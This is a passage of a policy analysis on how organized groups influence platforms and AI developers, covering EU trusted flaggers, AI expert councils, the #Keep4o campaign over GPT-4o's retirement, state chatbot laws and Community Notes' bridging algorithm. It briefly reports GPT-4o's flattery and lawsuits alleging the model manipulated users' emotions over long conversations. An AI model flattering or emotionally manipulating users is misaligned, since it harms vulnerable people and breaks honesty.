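HateAid reported most of the intimate pictures and sexual deepfakes to the sites that ignored it, so the legal duty had the least effect where the harm was severe. Similarly, Point de Contact's removal rate was 97% overall but 64% for intimate images published without consent.

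Ordinary users seem to wait much longer. The Slovak organization digiQ found that platforms removed over 85% of the illegal content it reported through channels for experts, while Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess reports made through the ordinary form, according to INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*. TikTok assessed ordinary reports in a median of half an hour but left up nearly 80% of the content. The figures from Germany and Slovakia concern different posts, so they don't measure the head start exactly, but they suggest it can be weeks long.

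Platforms don't always remove what organizations with special status report. The non-profit CyberWell is a voluntary partner of Meta, TikTok and YouTube, and Israel National News reported that major platforms, including X, removed 52.53% of the antisemitic content CyberWell reported in 2025. Van de Kerkhof cites an evaluation of an earlier German law that found platforms removed 18% of the content specialist complaint bodies reported and 14% of the content individuals reported.

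None of these figures measures accuracy. A flagger might send 1,000 reports, of which 900 concern illegal posts and 100 are mistakes. A careful platform that removes 95% of the illegal posts and 5% of the legal ones takes down 855 + 5 = 860, so the flagger's success rate is 86%. A careless platform that removes 97% of whatever the flagger sends takes down 970, including 97 legal posts, and the flagger's success rate rises to 97%. Complaints would reveal few of these wrongful removals. If one in ten of the 97 authors complained and won, the careless platform would reverse only about 1% of its removals.

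A 2017 copyright study, which van de Kerkhof also cites, found that platforms removed significantly more of what rights holders sent through privileged channels, often without much review. But Facebook didn't act on the Dutch interior ministry's reports of election disinformation, though that case involved only five requests. Copyright violations are often easier to recognize than disinformation, so a platform may trust flaggers more on some subjects than on others.

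### The dispute over REspect!

On 1 October 2024 the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2024), certified its first trusted flagger, REspect!, a reporting center run by a youth foundation in Baden-Württemberg. The center had collected reports of online hatred since 2017. Klaus Müller, the regulator's president, announced that illegal content, hate and fake news could now be removed very quickly and without bureaucratic hurdles. He described a wider power than the law creates, because Article 22 covers only illegal content and much hateful or false speech is legal. The newsletter Internet-Observatorium quoted his statement and argued that clumsy communication had helped the campaign that followed.

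Many posts and articles accused the Bundesnetzagentur of organizing censorship. Some pointed out that Müller belonged to the Green party and claimed that ministries run by Greens funded REspect!. The Bundesnetzagentur (2024) replied that neither it nor a flagger could decide what a platform removes. Parliament debated the matter on 18 October, and its digital committee discussed it on 6 November. The regulator concluded that, on the information available, REspect! still met the legal requirements.

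The critics were wrong about who decides, but some of their questions were good. A paper in the Bundestag, the German parliament, included questions about how many people at REspect! assessed posts and how many of its 20,532 criminal complaints had led to charges or convictions. The number of reports the center received doesn't show how often it was right, but the figures do show that it filtered them. In 2024 it received over 32,000 reports and took more than 11,200 to the police, or about one in three, according to ERYICA's *REspect! now "Trusted Flagger"*.

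heise online's *Digital Services Act* reported that the regulator certified three more trusted flaggers in June 2025, including the federations of online retailers and of consumer organizations. A pluralist would approve of admitting sellers and buyers on the same day. REspect! is harder to match with an opponent in the same channel, because Article 22 gives priority to requests to take content down, and no equivalent certificate exists for groups that want lawful posts restored.

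### Schemes that platforms run themselves

Platforms had trusted flaggers long before the DSA, and they can still run their own schemes. *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) reports that a study for the European Commission found 47 voluntary schemes. Platforms ran 31, civil society groups 12 and governments four. Flaggers often got in because of their reputation, which favors organizations the platforms already know.

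YouTube's Priority Flagger Program accepts organizations with expertise in any of its policy areas, and Meta's Trusted Partner program is equally broad. Priority Flaggers can get a video reviewed sooner, but YouTube decides whether it breaks the rules.

Internews, a non-profit that supports independent media and was one of Meta's partners, reviewed that program in 2023. It found that partners sometimes waited months for a reply, even to urgent reports, while partners in Ukraine generally got faster answers. Some of HateAid's reports also went unanswered, despite a legal duty to respond. But HateAid had to publish the number of unanswered reports, and it can take them to a regulator. Meta's partners had no such regulator to turn to, and Meta could decide which countries got quick replies.

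Twitter created its Trust and Safety Council in 2016 and invited outside organizations, eventually around 100, to advise on its products and rules. The members could warn the company that a planned change would expose people to harassment, but they couldn't block it. In December 2022, a few weeks after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company dissolved the council by e-mail shortly before a scheduled meeting. Nothing obliged Musk to consult the members or explain the decision to them.

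Outsiders also know little about who has access to voluntary schemes. Van de Kerkhof cites research suggesting that platforms talk readily about their charity partners but much less about governments and rights holders. This may give the public the impression that privileged access mainly helps vulnerable people. Article 22's public list shows which bodies are certified, but it doesn't cover the private arrangements that continue alongside it.

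### Expert councils and reviewers at AI companies

Article 22 does not help an epilepsy charity whose members get dangerous advice from a chatbot. The advice is usually legal, and the developer's model wrote it, so there is no illegal post by a user to report. The charity depends on whatever access the developer offers.

In October 2025 OpenAI announced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, made up of eight researchers and clinicians who study mental health and technology. OpenAI chose the members and said it remained responsible for its decisions. It said several of them had already advised it on its parental controls, including how to word alerts to parents whose teenagers may be in distress. The announcement gave the members' names and backgrounds but not their advice, so outsiders couldn't compare that advice with what OpenAI built.

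Reviewers commented on Claude's constitution, but Anthropic had the final say over the text. Someone who reads only the final version can't tell which sentences a reviewer improved or which objections the company rejected. OpenAI disclosed more after its 2025 consultation with members of the public by reporting what its reviewers had done with the proposed changes.

| Channel | Who chooses the members | What members can do | How it ended or stands |
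|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 | National regulators | Demand a prompt decision on illegal content | 71 bodies in April 2026 |
| YouTube Priority Flagger Program | Google | Get reports reviewed sooner | Running in 2026 |
| Meta Trusted Partner program | Meta | Report content through a special channel | Running in 2026 |
| Twitter Trust and Safety Council | Twitter | Advise on products and rules | Dissolved in December 2022 |
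| OpenAI's well-being council | OpenAI | Advise | Announced in October 2025 |
| Reviewers of Claude's constitution | Anthropic | Comment on the text | Anthropic published the constitution in 2026 |

AI councils are more like Twitter's council than like the trusted flagger system under Article 22, because the company decides who joins, what to ask them and when to stop consulting them. Council members also have a broader task than trusted flaggers. When HateAid reports an insult, it only has to show that the insult breaks a law the legislature has already passed. A member of an AI council may help decide what the rule should be.

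Expertise settles some of those decisions but not others. A neurologist can tell a developer that nobody should put a spoon in the mouth of a person having a seizure, and few people would object to leaving that decision to experts. Whether a chatbot should discuss contraception with a 15-year-old depends partly on evidence about harm and partly on how much privacy a teenager should have from her parents. A psychologist's training gives her no special authority on the privacy question. If the council has no teenagers or religious parents, her personal opinion may stand in for theirs.

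### Capture, company control and pressure from governments

Trusted flaggers and stakeholder councils have real advantages over anonymous ratings. A few informed people can improve a rule more than a large number of clicks can. A named organization also has a reputation to lose, and a certified one can lose its status. The risks are that the organizations have their own interests, the company chooses the members, and governments can use members as go-betweens.

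Trusted flaggers look for a particular kind of harm, so they have a reason to report doubtful cases. Van de Kerkhof cites research finding that groups in favor of more moderation have outweighed those in favor of less. The same imbalance could arise on an AI council of specialists in self-harm, addiction and child safety, since people who find warnings tiresome have no organization to represent them. One remedy is to give a seat to someone whose job is to argue for fewer restrictions.

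A company that picks a council's members can get the advice it wants without misleading anyone. If 40 honest, well-qualified people are willing to serve, 30 of them critical of a planned feature and ten in favor, the company can appoint the ten and report that its independent experts agreed unanimously. Independence rules don't prevent this, because the bias comes from the selection rather than from payments.

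Whether a flagger can take payments from platforms is also open to argument because, as HateAid notes, the DSA doesn't define independence. HateAid bans donations from social networks and requires its employees to get approval for second jobs. Another flagger told Sekwenz and her colleagues that negligible funding from platforms was acceptable. Council members paid by an AI developer can't meet HateAid's standard, but if they aren't paid, only people with another source of income can afford to take part.

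Governments can use a privileged channel to obtain removals they would otherwise need a law to order. Israel's Supreme Court found that a police cyber unit's reports to platforms were acts of the state that needed a legal basis, but it saw no direct violation of free expression without proof that the platforms had stopped making their own decisions. In Murthy v. Missouri (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs challenging White House requests to remove posts about Covid-19 had no standing, so it never decided whether the requests amounted to coercion.

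State bodies can also apply for trusted flagger status under Article 22, as the Central Bank of Ireland did. Article 22 covers only reports of illegal content, which makes abuse harder, but van de Kerkhof found gaps. A trusted flagger can still report legal posts for breaking a platform's own rules. Those reports fall outside the Article 22 procedure, and the flagger can leave them out of its annual figures. A flagger in Hungary, where the law restricts LGBT content in advertisements, might also get a careless platform to remove an advertisement in countries where it is legal.

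A report under one country's law can get a post removed worldwide, as HateAid's figures show. HateAid argued each case under German law. Of the 271 posts that platforms removed, they blocked 51 only in Germany, but took down 203 worldwide because they judged that the posts also broke their own rules. This may be a good result for violent insults, but it means platforms made most of the removals under their own rules, which no parliament wrote.

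A shared AI could spread one country's preferences in the same way. A ministry that wanted a chatbot to avoid a subject could fund an organization that already has a seat on the developer's council, and the organization could present the request as a public health matter. If the developer changed the default for everyone, users abroad would get the change without knowing a government had asked for it. A funding declaration would reveal the link only if it covered the organization's donors as well as the council member's own fee.

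### Disclosures that would show who benefits

The annual reports that Article 22 requires don't have to include the share of removals that platforms later reversed, and that share would understate wrongful removals because few users complain. An independent lawyer could instead check a random sample of 200 removed posts for each large flagger. If the lawyer found that 10% were legal, the true figure would probably lie between about 6% and 14%, which is precise enough to tell a careful flagger from a careless one. Platforms could also tell users when a trusted flagger reported them, so that regulators could compare how often those users and others win their complaints.

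The public record of removals needs to be fixed first. Sekwenz and her colleagues showed trusted flaggers data from the EU's database of moderation decisions, and several couldn't match it with their own work. One had sent tens of reports but thought fewer than ten appeared. Platforms may have recorded removals as breaches of their own rules rather than of the law, as they did with most of HateAid's. The Commission may fix some of this through guidelines on what flaggers should report. It published a draft in May 2026 and planned to adopt the final version in the second half of the year (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft trusted flaggers guidelines*, 2026).

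To find out whether certification entrenches organized groups, a regulator would also need to know who stays out. It could publish the number of refused and abandoned applications, along with the applicants' size and subject. A stronger test would offer to pay the application costs of a randomly chosen half of interested small organizations. If many more of the funded ones applied and qualified, money had been the obstacle. If they applied but failed, the criteria or a lack of expertise would be the more likely reason.

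An AI company could disclose more without waiting for a law. For each council, it could publish how it found the members, who else it considered, what the members and their employers receive, and which governments fund those employers. It could also publish the questions it asked, the advice it received, including any dissent, and, within a fixed time, its reply to each recommendation. It would withhold only details that would help people misuse the model. After a year, outsiders could check whether the company had changed any plan it wanted to keep.

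Those records would also show whom the council helps. The epilepsy charity, a trade association and a user with no organization behind her could each submit a documented complaint. If the developer answered all three equally fast and changed the model at similar rates for complaints of similar quality, the council would be giving people access to expertise without favoring its members. If the user's complaint went unanswered until an organization on the council repeated it, she would need a sponsor to be heard, and the developer would have chosen the possible sponsors in advance.

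## What groups have obtained from AI companies so far

Unorganized users can sometimes win changes without a sponsor. In August 2025, ChatGPT users with no association or council seat got OpenAI to bring back a model it had withdrawn three days earlier. Since then, attorneys general, local prosecutors, technology companies and the same users, by then better organized, have tried to change how chatbots behave or which laws apply to them. Some got what they wanted, though in several cases it is hard to tell whether their pressure was the reason.

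### How users got GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, made it ChatGPT's default model and removed most users' access to GPT-4o, the model whose flattery had embarrassed the company in April. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, complaints filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit almost immediately. Some users relied on an older model for work, and others felt they had lost a companion. One post that said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression got 10,000 upvotes.

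On Sunday Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4o would return. He also raised paying users' limits on GPT-5's reasoning features and said ChatGPT would start showing which model was answering. He said that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on for work had been a mistake.

OpenAI brought GPT-4o back only for paying users, as an option, and kept GPT-5 as the default. People who preferred GPT-5 lost nothing, so the return of GPT-4o didn't by itself change the shared model.

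OpenAI's account is the best evidence that the protest caused the reversal. OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had acted on clear feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users", its paying subscribers, who wanted more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It also wrote that this feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality. Those models served everybody, so a minority of subscribers may have changed the default for hundreds of millions of people. But OpenAI wrote this while telling the same subscribers that it was about to remove GPT-4o again, so it had a reason to stress how well it had listened.

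### Lai's study of the protest

Many of the protesters used the hashtag #Keep4o on X. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected the public English posts that used it between 6 and 14 August 2025. Removing duplicates left 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. More than half of the accounts posted only once, while the ten most active wrote 28.1% of the posts. About 40% of the posts were replies, and more than a third of those replies went to Altman.

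Two researchers read every post and marked it for ten themes, such as using the model to automate work or treating it as a companion. They agreed about 95% of the time, but a measure that corrects for chance agreement averaged only 0.51 out of 1, partly because some themes were very rare. About 13% of the posts described practical reliance on GPT-4o, about 27% described an emotional bond, and 6% described both. One user, who had named the model Rui, wrote that without 4o "he's not Rui".

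These figures are shares of posts, which newspapers easily mistake for shares of people. National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* (2026), for example, reported that over a fifth of users called the chatbot a companion. But Lai's sample counted every post separately, including 79 from its busiest account.

Lai also asked why private disappointment turned into a protest about rights. A program scored each post for words about losing a choice, from 0 for none to 3 for words such as "forced" or "imposed". It separately marked posts that demanded rights, consent or a say in decisions, and posts that expressed grief or betrayal.

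| Words about losing a choice | Posts | Share demanding rights | Share expressing grief or betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or an indirect hint (0–1) | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| The removal of a choice (2) | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Coercion (3) | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Posts that mentioned any loss of choice were 1.85 times as likely to demand rights as posts that didn't. Lai found no clear link between lost choice and grief. Lai concluded that taking away people's choice helped turn individual complaints into a collective protest about fairness.

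The evidence for that is thin. The jump to 51.6% comes from 16 posts, and a few very active people could have written most of them. Lai's confidence intervals assume the posts are independent, so they are probably too narrow. The program also missed many posts that human readers marked as mentioning a lost choice. Someone who writes that OpenAI "forced" a model on her has already started to complain about her rights, so the two kinds of language would tend to appear together whatever caused the protest.

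Every post in the sample carried the campaign's hashtag, so the study can't explain why some users protested while others accepted GPT-5. The #keep4o movement still presented it as an explanation in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), claiming that a user whose agency OpenAI violates is twice as likely to join the resistance. Lai had described an association in the wording of posts and warned that nine days of English posts on one platform might not represent other users.

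Lai's reading of the posts also suggests why the users complained instead of leaving. Few wrote about moving to a competitor. A person who believes that her companion exists only inside GPT-4o can't take it to another company, so her only option is to put pressure on OpenAI. A developer therefore can't rely on cancelled subscriptions to measure how much such users mind a change.

### Why the second campaign failed

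On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said its newer models had the qualities people had missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) credited passionate fans with saving the model the first time, but reported that OpenAI was now determined to shut it down.

The users were better organized than in August. The #keep4o movement had collected more than 1,070 testimonials and surveyed 604 people. It demanded GPT-4o's return, a signed apology, and the release of the model's weights, the numbers others would need to run it. The movement promised a mass cancellation of subscriptions if OpenAI refused. National Herald reported that users in China, where the government blocks ChatGPT, wrote to investors including Microsoft and SoftBank.

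OpenAI retired GPT-4o on schedule, but developers could still use it in their own software (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

The campaign continued with smaller requests. The Chinese technology site ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that the main petition, started in April 2025, had 23,930 signatures by October 2026, while a petition for the model's weights had 472. About 30 people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in late February, with several hundred paper cranes. In July an alliance led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights, or at least to promise not to delete them. OpenAI didn't respond. According to ITHome, the campaign's only win came in August 2025.

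Campaigners dispute the 0.1% figure. They say OpenAI divided by a total of about 800 million users, most of whom don't pay and couldn't select GPT-4o. They also say ChatGPT kept switching people to newer models, so anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to switch back by hand. Both sides' numbers could be right. 0.1% of 800 million is 800,000 people. If one user in twenty could choose GPT-4o, those 800,000 would be 2% of the people with a choice.

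OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o and other old models in August, without notice. This affected people who used them for work as well as those who were attached to them. By January most of these people had moved on, and those who remained were asking OpenAI to maintain an old model indefinitely for a shrinking group.

Lawsuits also put pressure on OpenAI from the other side. ITHome reports that families began suing the company in August 2025, and that seven more lawsuits in November alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. OpenAI didn't mention the lawsuits when it explained the retirement, so outsiders can't tell how much they influenced the decision.

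On 10 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire ChatGPT's Standard Voice Mode on 11 December. The petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) asks the company to keep the mode available alongside its replacement. Like GPT-4o's users before them, the petitioners want to keep an option for themselves without changing everyone else's default.

### Which theory #Keep4o fits

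Olson's theory explains why nearly all #Keep4o supporters left the work to others. The campaign offered no selective incentive to take part, and OpenAI's decision would apply to supporters whether or not they posted. At most about 3% of the 800,000 daily users signed the main petition. The protest's success in August is closer to Oliver and Marwell's idea of a critical mass, in which a few unusually committed people obtain a good for many.

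The protest didn't need a formal organization because taking part was easy. But posting was just as easy in February 2026, when the users lost, so ease of participation can't explain the different outcomes.

The pluralists' account fits August 2025 best. A sudden change threatened some people, they found one another, and OpenAI gave them an option without taking anything from its other users. Pluralists could even use the intensity argument to defend keeping GPT-4o in February. Suppose keeping it would have cost each of the other 799.2 million users one cent a year in slower improvements. Removing it would then have caused a larger total loss to its 800,000 users if the model was worth more than about $10 a year to each of them. Someone who calls it her best friend would presumably pay that much.

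The lawsuits are about this same attachment, though. If some users valued GPT-4o because it had made them dependent on it, their distress at losing it is partly a harm the model caused, yet adding up what people would pay counts that distress as a reason to keep the model. This is Kendall and Carey's objection that a decision-maker has to judge which intense preferences should count.

### Attorneys general and prosecutors

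In December 2025, 42 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Character.AI's developer. They cited several deaths linked to chatbots, including the suicides of a 14-year-old and a 16-year-old. According to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025), they wanted safety testing, procedures for recalling a faulty product and clear warnings to users. They asked for meetings and gave the companies until 16 January 2026 to commit.

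This group faces none of the difficulties that keep a latent group from acting. It has 42 members with salaried staff, and each can sue. Kentucky's attorney general did so soon afterward, in the first lawsuit by a state against Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*.

Companies changed their products around this time, but the letter may not have been the reason. Bloomberg Government reported that Meta and Character.AI had barred minors from their chatbots, and that Google and Character.AI had settled lawsuits in January. Character.AI announced its ban in October 2025, before the attorneys general sent their letter. OpenAI reported on 29 January, 13 days after the deadline, that it had introduced software in most markets to estimate which users were under 18. It presented this as preparation for a less restricted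 version of ChatGPT for adults.

In December 2026, a year later, a smaller coalition tried the same method. Twenty-one members of Prosecutors Against Gun Violence, including all five New York City district attorneys, wrote to ten companies, WSOC-TV reported. They asked developers to block information that could facilitate gun violence, such as how to build an untraceable gun. They also asked the companies to have people review dangerous conversations and refer serious threats to the police or mental health teams, and to publish and audit their firearm policies. None of the companies had replied publicly when the letters became news.

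One of the prosecutors' requests shows how an established body can push a shared AI toward caution. The prosecutors want the chatbot to enter a "crisis protocol" if a user mentions firearms and shows violent or suicidal intent, and the user couldn't undo it by calling the conversation role play. This could save lives, but it would also stop a novelist who was writing a scene about an armed and desperate character, and novelists have no organization that watches chatbot rules.

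OpenAI had already changed its practice on threats before the prosecutors wrote. In February 2026 a woman killed eight people in a mass shooting in British Columbia. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account months earlier without telling the police, because its reviewers had seen no credible and imminent plan. The company later told Canadian lawmakers that it would have referred the account to the police under its new procedures. The shooting and the lawmakers' questions seem to have produced this change without a campaign by a coalition.

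### Robby Starbuck's settlement with Meta

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta for defamation after its AI generated false claims that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta settled in August 2025. Under the settlement, Starbuck would advise the company on removing political bias from its AI tools, according to Platformer, which cited the Wall Street Journal.

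The lawsuit clearly caused the settlement, and Starbuck didn't need a coalition to bring it. He had a legal claim that almost no other user had, because the false statement named him. Meta could have corrected that statement without taking his advice on politics. That advice reaches beyond his own case, because what counts as political bias affects the answers everybody gets.

Starbuck's role as an adviser to Meta gives him an opportunity to influence its model, but Meta has published no list of changes that resulted from his advice. He obtained the role by suing the company, whereas OpenAI chose the experts on its well-being council for their research or clinical work.

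### Industry and the state chatbot laws

Companies can also use legislatures to protect how their chatbots already work. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho in March 2026. All six closely resembled a law Oregon had just passed, which requires chatbots to remind users that they aren't talking to a human and to prevent answers that encourage suicidal thoughts. But the bills had changes that suited the industry.

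- Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could spare companies such as Meta and Google.
- The bills limited users' ability to sue, and the most restrictive ones allowed only the attorney general to enforce the law.
- They narrowed the cases in which a company must treat a user as a child. Arizona's rules covered only a minor who held an account.

The similar wording suggests coordination, but Transformer didn't establish who wrote it. Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative proposed changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said it had seen no model bill. It also criticized the provisions on children, but for a different reason than safety advocates did, arguing that Hawaii's version could force companies to verify users' ages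 or collect too much data about them.

Google has hidden its part in lobbying before. The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill, officially* (2025) reported that the company had organized business owners against a California privacy bill it didn't officially oppose. An appeal even reached a woman in Rhode Island. This makes a hidden role in the chatbot bills easier to believe, but it isn't evidence of one.

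The bills had mixed success. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) lists 11 states that had passed chatbot laws by June 2026, including Colorado, Georgia, Idaho and Nebraska. Google had openly backed bills in Nebraska, Hawaii and Arizona, but only Nebraska had a chatbot law by then. Google's influence there is uncertain, because Nebraska's bill had looked dead in March and the state may have passed a different text.

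Colorado's governor signed its chatbot bill on 29 May 2026, and the law takes effect in January 2027. *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts* (Fox and Shah, 2026) points to its exemptions. A version the Colorado General Assembly published before the signing excluded software designed mainly for shopping, product recommendations or customer service. Under that wording, a supplement company's own shopping assistant could recommend pills without following the bill's chatbot rules.

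Advocates disagreed about the result. Critics told Transformer that weak laws would let legislators feel they had solved the problem while children remained unprotected. Healthier Colorado (2026), a health advocacy group, praised Colorado's law for its penalties of $20,000 per violation with no upper limit. It also rejected the complaint that companies would have to do only what they found "technically feasible", arguing that this standard depends on what a system can do, regardless of the cost to the company.

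Legislators also received a rival to industry's text, Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model bill endorsed by more than 70 consumer, labor and child-safety organizations. It would treat chatbots like any other product that can injure people. Its backers published it under their own names, so legislators know whose interests it serves. The six bills were also a small part of the activity. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, far more than a single coalition could have written.

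### Comparing the cases

| Who applied pressure | Size and organization | Main demand | Result | Did the pressure cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o users, August 2025 | Thousands, with no formal organization | Bring GPT-4o back | OpenAI restored it for paying users | Yes, by OpenAI's account |
| GPT-4o users, 2026 | Over 20,000 signatures and a loose coalition | Keep GPT-4o or release its weights | OpenAI retired it on schedule | The campaign failed |
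| Attorneys general | 42 officials with staff and the power to sue | Testing, recalls and warnings | Some companies restricted minors | Unclear, since lawsuits and earlier plans also explain it |
| Prosecutors Against Gun Violence | 21 officials | Safeguards on firearms | No public reply when the letters became news | Too early to tell |
| Robby Starbuck | One person with a lawsuit | Redress for a false claim | A settlement and an advisory role | Yes |
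| Google and other technology companies | A few large companies and a trade group | Exemptions and fewer lawsuits | Mixed, with exemptions in Colorado's bill | Unclear, since nobody has shown who wrote the text |

This list leaves out campaigns that nobody reported. Suppose 100 organizations privately ask developers to change a rule and 20 succeed, while ten groups protest in public and one succeeds. Someone relying on news reports would find only one success, although private requests worked twice as often and produced 20 times as many changes. If the supplement sellers persuaded a developer to soften a warning, neither side would have much reason to announce it. The list therefore probably misses many of the small commercial coalitions that Olson thought would do best.

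In the cases that became public, larger or better organized groups didn't consistently win. GPT-4o's users won when they were disorganized and lost after they had organized, and one man got a defined role at Meta while 42 attorneys general were still asking for meetings. The winners' requests were also easy to grant. OpenAI only had to put an old model back on a menu, and Meta only had to listen to an adviser. None of these cases clearly shows a coalition making a developer adopt a default that most users would reject. The closest is OpenAI's statement that subscribers' feedback shaped its later models, but most users may have liked the warmer answers too.

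The cases also do not show that individuals usually have more influence than coalitions. Starbuck could sue because the model had made a damaging false claim about him by name. A kidney patient who gets bad advice about ibuprofen would have to show that it injured her, and a user who merely dislikes a default has no claim. Someone who secretly shifted a model with hundreds of fake accounts would keep quiet about it, as the supplement sellers would, so she would not appear on this list.

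## Whether rating rules can limit coordinated groups without silencing minorities

Companies that press a developer in private, or have their staff quietly give a model's warning low ratings, leave little for reporters to find. A developer that wants to limit these companies' influence has to decide how to count ratings before it knows who is behind them. It could give more weight to ratings on which opponents agree, consult a recruited sample, limit each account's influence, look for signs of coordination, or ask groups to declare themselves. Each of these rules also shuts out some people with honest complaints.

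### Rewarding agreement between opponents

On Community Notes, X's correction system, volunteers write short notes about misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Researchers call this bridging-based ranking. Meta has adopted the same core method.

The software treats each rating as a number (1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful, 0 for not helpful) and tries to predict it:

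predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

- μ is a baseline that applies to every rater and every note. On X it is about 0.17.
- i_u is how lenient rater u is compared with other raters.
- i_n is how helpful note n seems after the software has allowed for everything else.
- f_u is the rater's position on a scale of opinion, and f_n is the note's position on the same scale. Their product is positive when rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

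X's software estimates all these values from the record of who rated what, choosing the ones that bring its predictions closest to the real ratings. X doesn't ask raters about their politics, but in practice the scale mostly follows the main political divide. A note qualifies if i_n is above 0.4 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose two notes each receive ten ratings, all "helpful". The raters are neither lenient nor harsh, so i_u is 0, and each rater is at either 0.5 or −0.5 on the scale. For the software to predict a rating of 1, the terms other than μ must add up to about 0.83.

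All ten raters of the first note are at position 0.5. Their approval could be explained by a high i_n (the note is good) or a high f_n (the note suits their side). The software penalizes large values of both, but the penalty on i_n is five times the penalty on f_n, so it attributes more of the approval to the shared viewpoint, giving i_n = 0.35 and f_n = 0.86. The note fails both tests. Thousands more approvals from the same position wouldn't help, because i_n would never exceed about 0.37.

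The second note has five raters on each side. A high f_n would improve the predictions for one side and worsen them for the other, so f_n is 0 and i_n rises to 0.72. That is enough for the note to qualify, also with ten approvals.

A rule that requires support from a group's opponents is a real obstacle to a coalition whose members all think alike. The coalition can't succeed just by adding more people, as it could on a channel that counts clicks.

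### What coordinated raters could still do

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), Truong, Wu and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated raters and notes, so they knew which notes were actually helpful. Each main run had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, in proportions that matched the real data.

Coordinated raters marked down only the helpful notes on one side of the scale. When they made up about 20% of all raters, the algorithm suppressed every helpful note they targeted and left the other side's notes unaffected. The two sides' results began to diverge when coordinated raters made up about 5% of the total. Suppressing 90% of the targeted notes took between 5% and 19% of raters, and the share was lower when honest raters were polarized or rated mostly one side's notes.

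X already had a filter that removes raters whose ratings match the final decisions less than two-thirds of the time. It worked while bad raters were rare. In a separate test, dishonest raters marked down every helpful note without coordinating. The filter stopped working once they made up about 12% of raters, because they had changed the decisions it checked their ratings against.

Even when all raters were honest, the algorithm failed to publish 30–40% of helpful notes in the baseline test and more than 80% when raters varied widely in leniency. It missed only 1.3% in a small test where all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes. The tests differed in other ways, but the results suggest that bridging needs many ratings per note to work well.

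Each simulated rater's bias was a single number, as the algorithm assumes, though real people are more complicated. A fifth of X's raters would also be about 230,000 people, which few coalitions can recruit. But Truong and colleagues scattered their bad raters at random. A coalition that cares about one subject could have all its members rate notes on that subject, so it would probably need far fewer people.

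A group might also use the system to promote a poor note. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) uses data from X to estimate how often a group could do this by faking agreement between opposing sides. Of all the notes that had fallen short of the threshold, up to 31.6% would cross it with fewer than ten extra ratings. The share was up to 10.7% for notes with below-median scores, at most 1% for the lowest-scoring quarter and zero for the very worst. Faking agreement therefore mainly helps mediocre notes that already have some support.

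The seven researchers, four of whom work on Community Notes, tested only the core formula, without X's other safeguards. That probably makes manipulation look easier than it is on the live site. They also did not count ratings from other people, who might notice a bad note once X displayed it and vote it down.

### Why broad agreement gives some groups a veto

A rule that prevents one side from pushing a note through also lets that side block a note. Suppose 20 people rate a note, ten at each position on the scale, with the same settings as before.

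| Approvals at 0.5 | Approvals at −0.5 | i_n | f_n | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.45 | Qualifies |
| 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.46 | 0.54 | Fails |
| 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.46 | 0 | Qualifies |

Fourteen of the 20 raters approve in both the second and third cases, but the six objectors block the note when they are all on the same side and not when they are split between the sides. Notes on X receive about 70 ratings on average. If the raters divided evenly between the sides, 20 people on one side could block a note even if everyone on the other side approved it.

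X's records don't show how often this kind of blocking happens. Of the 1.85 million notes that volunteers had written by January 2025, 88.1% were still waiting for more ratings, but many of those probably attracted too little interest rather than being blocked.

How much a veto helps a group depends on what the shared AI does when people don't agree. Suppose a chatbot refuses to discuss contraception with 15-year-olds, and the developer will change this only with support from both sides. Religious conservatives can keep the refusal in place by rating every proposed change poorly. If the chatbot already answers such questions, the same rule stops them from getting the answers removed without the other side's support. A bridging rule, which requires support from both sides, therefore favors people who like the current default, and the developer set that default.

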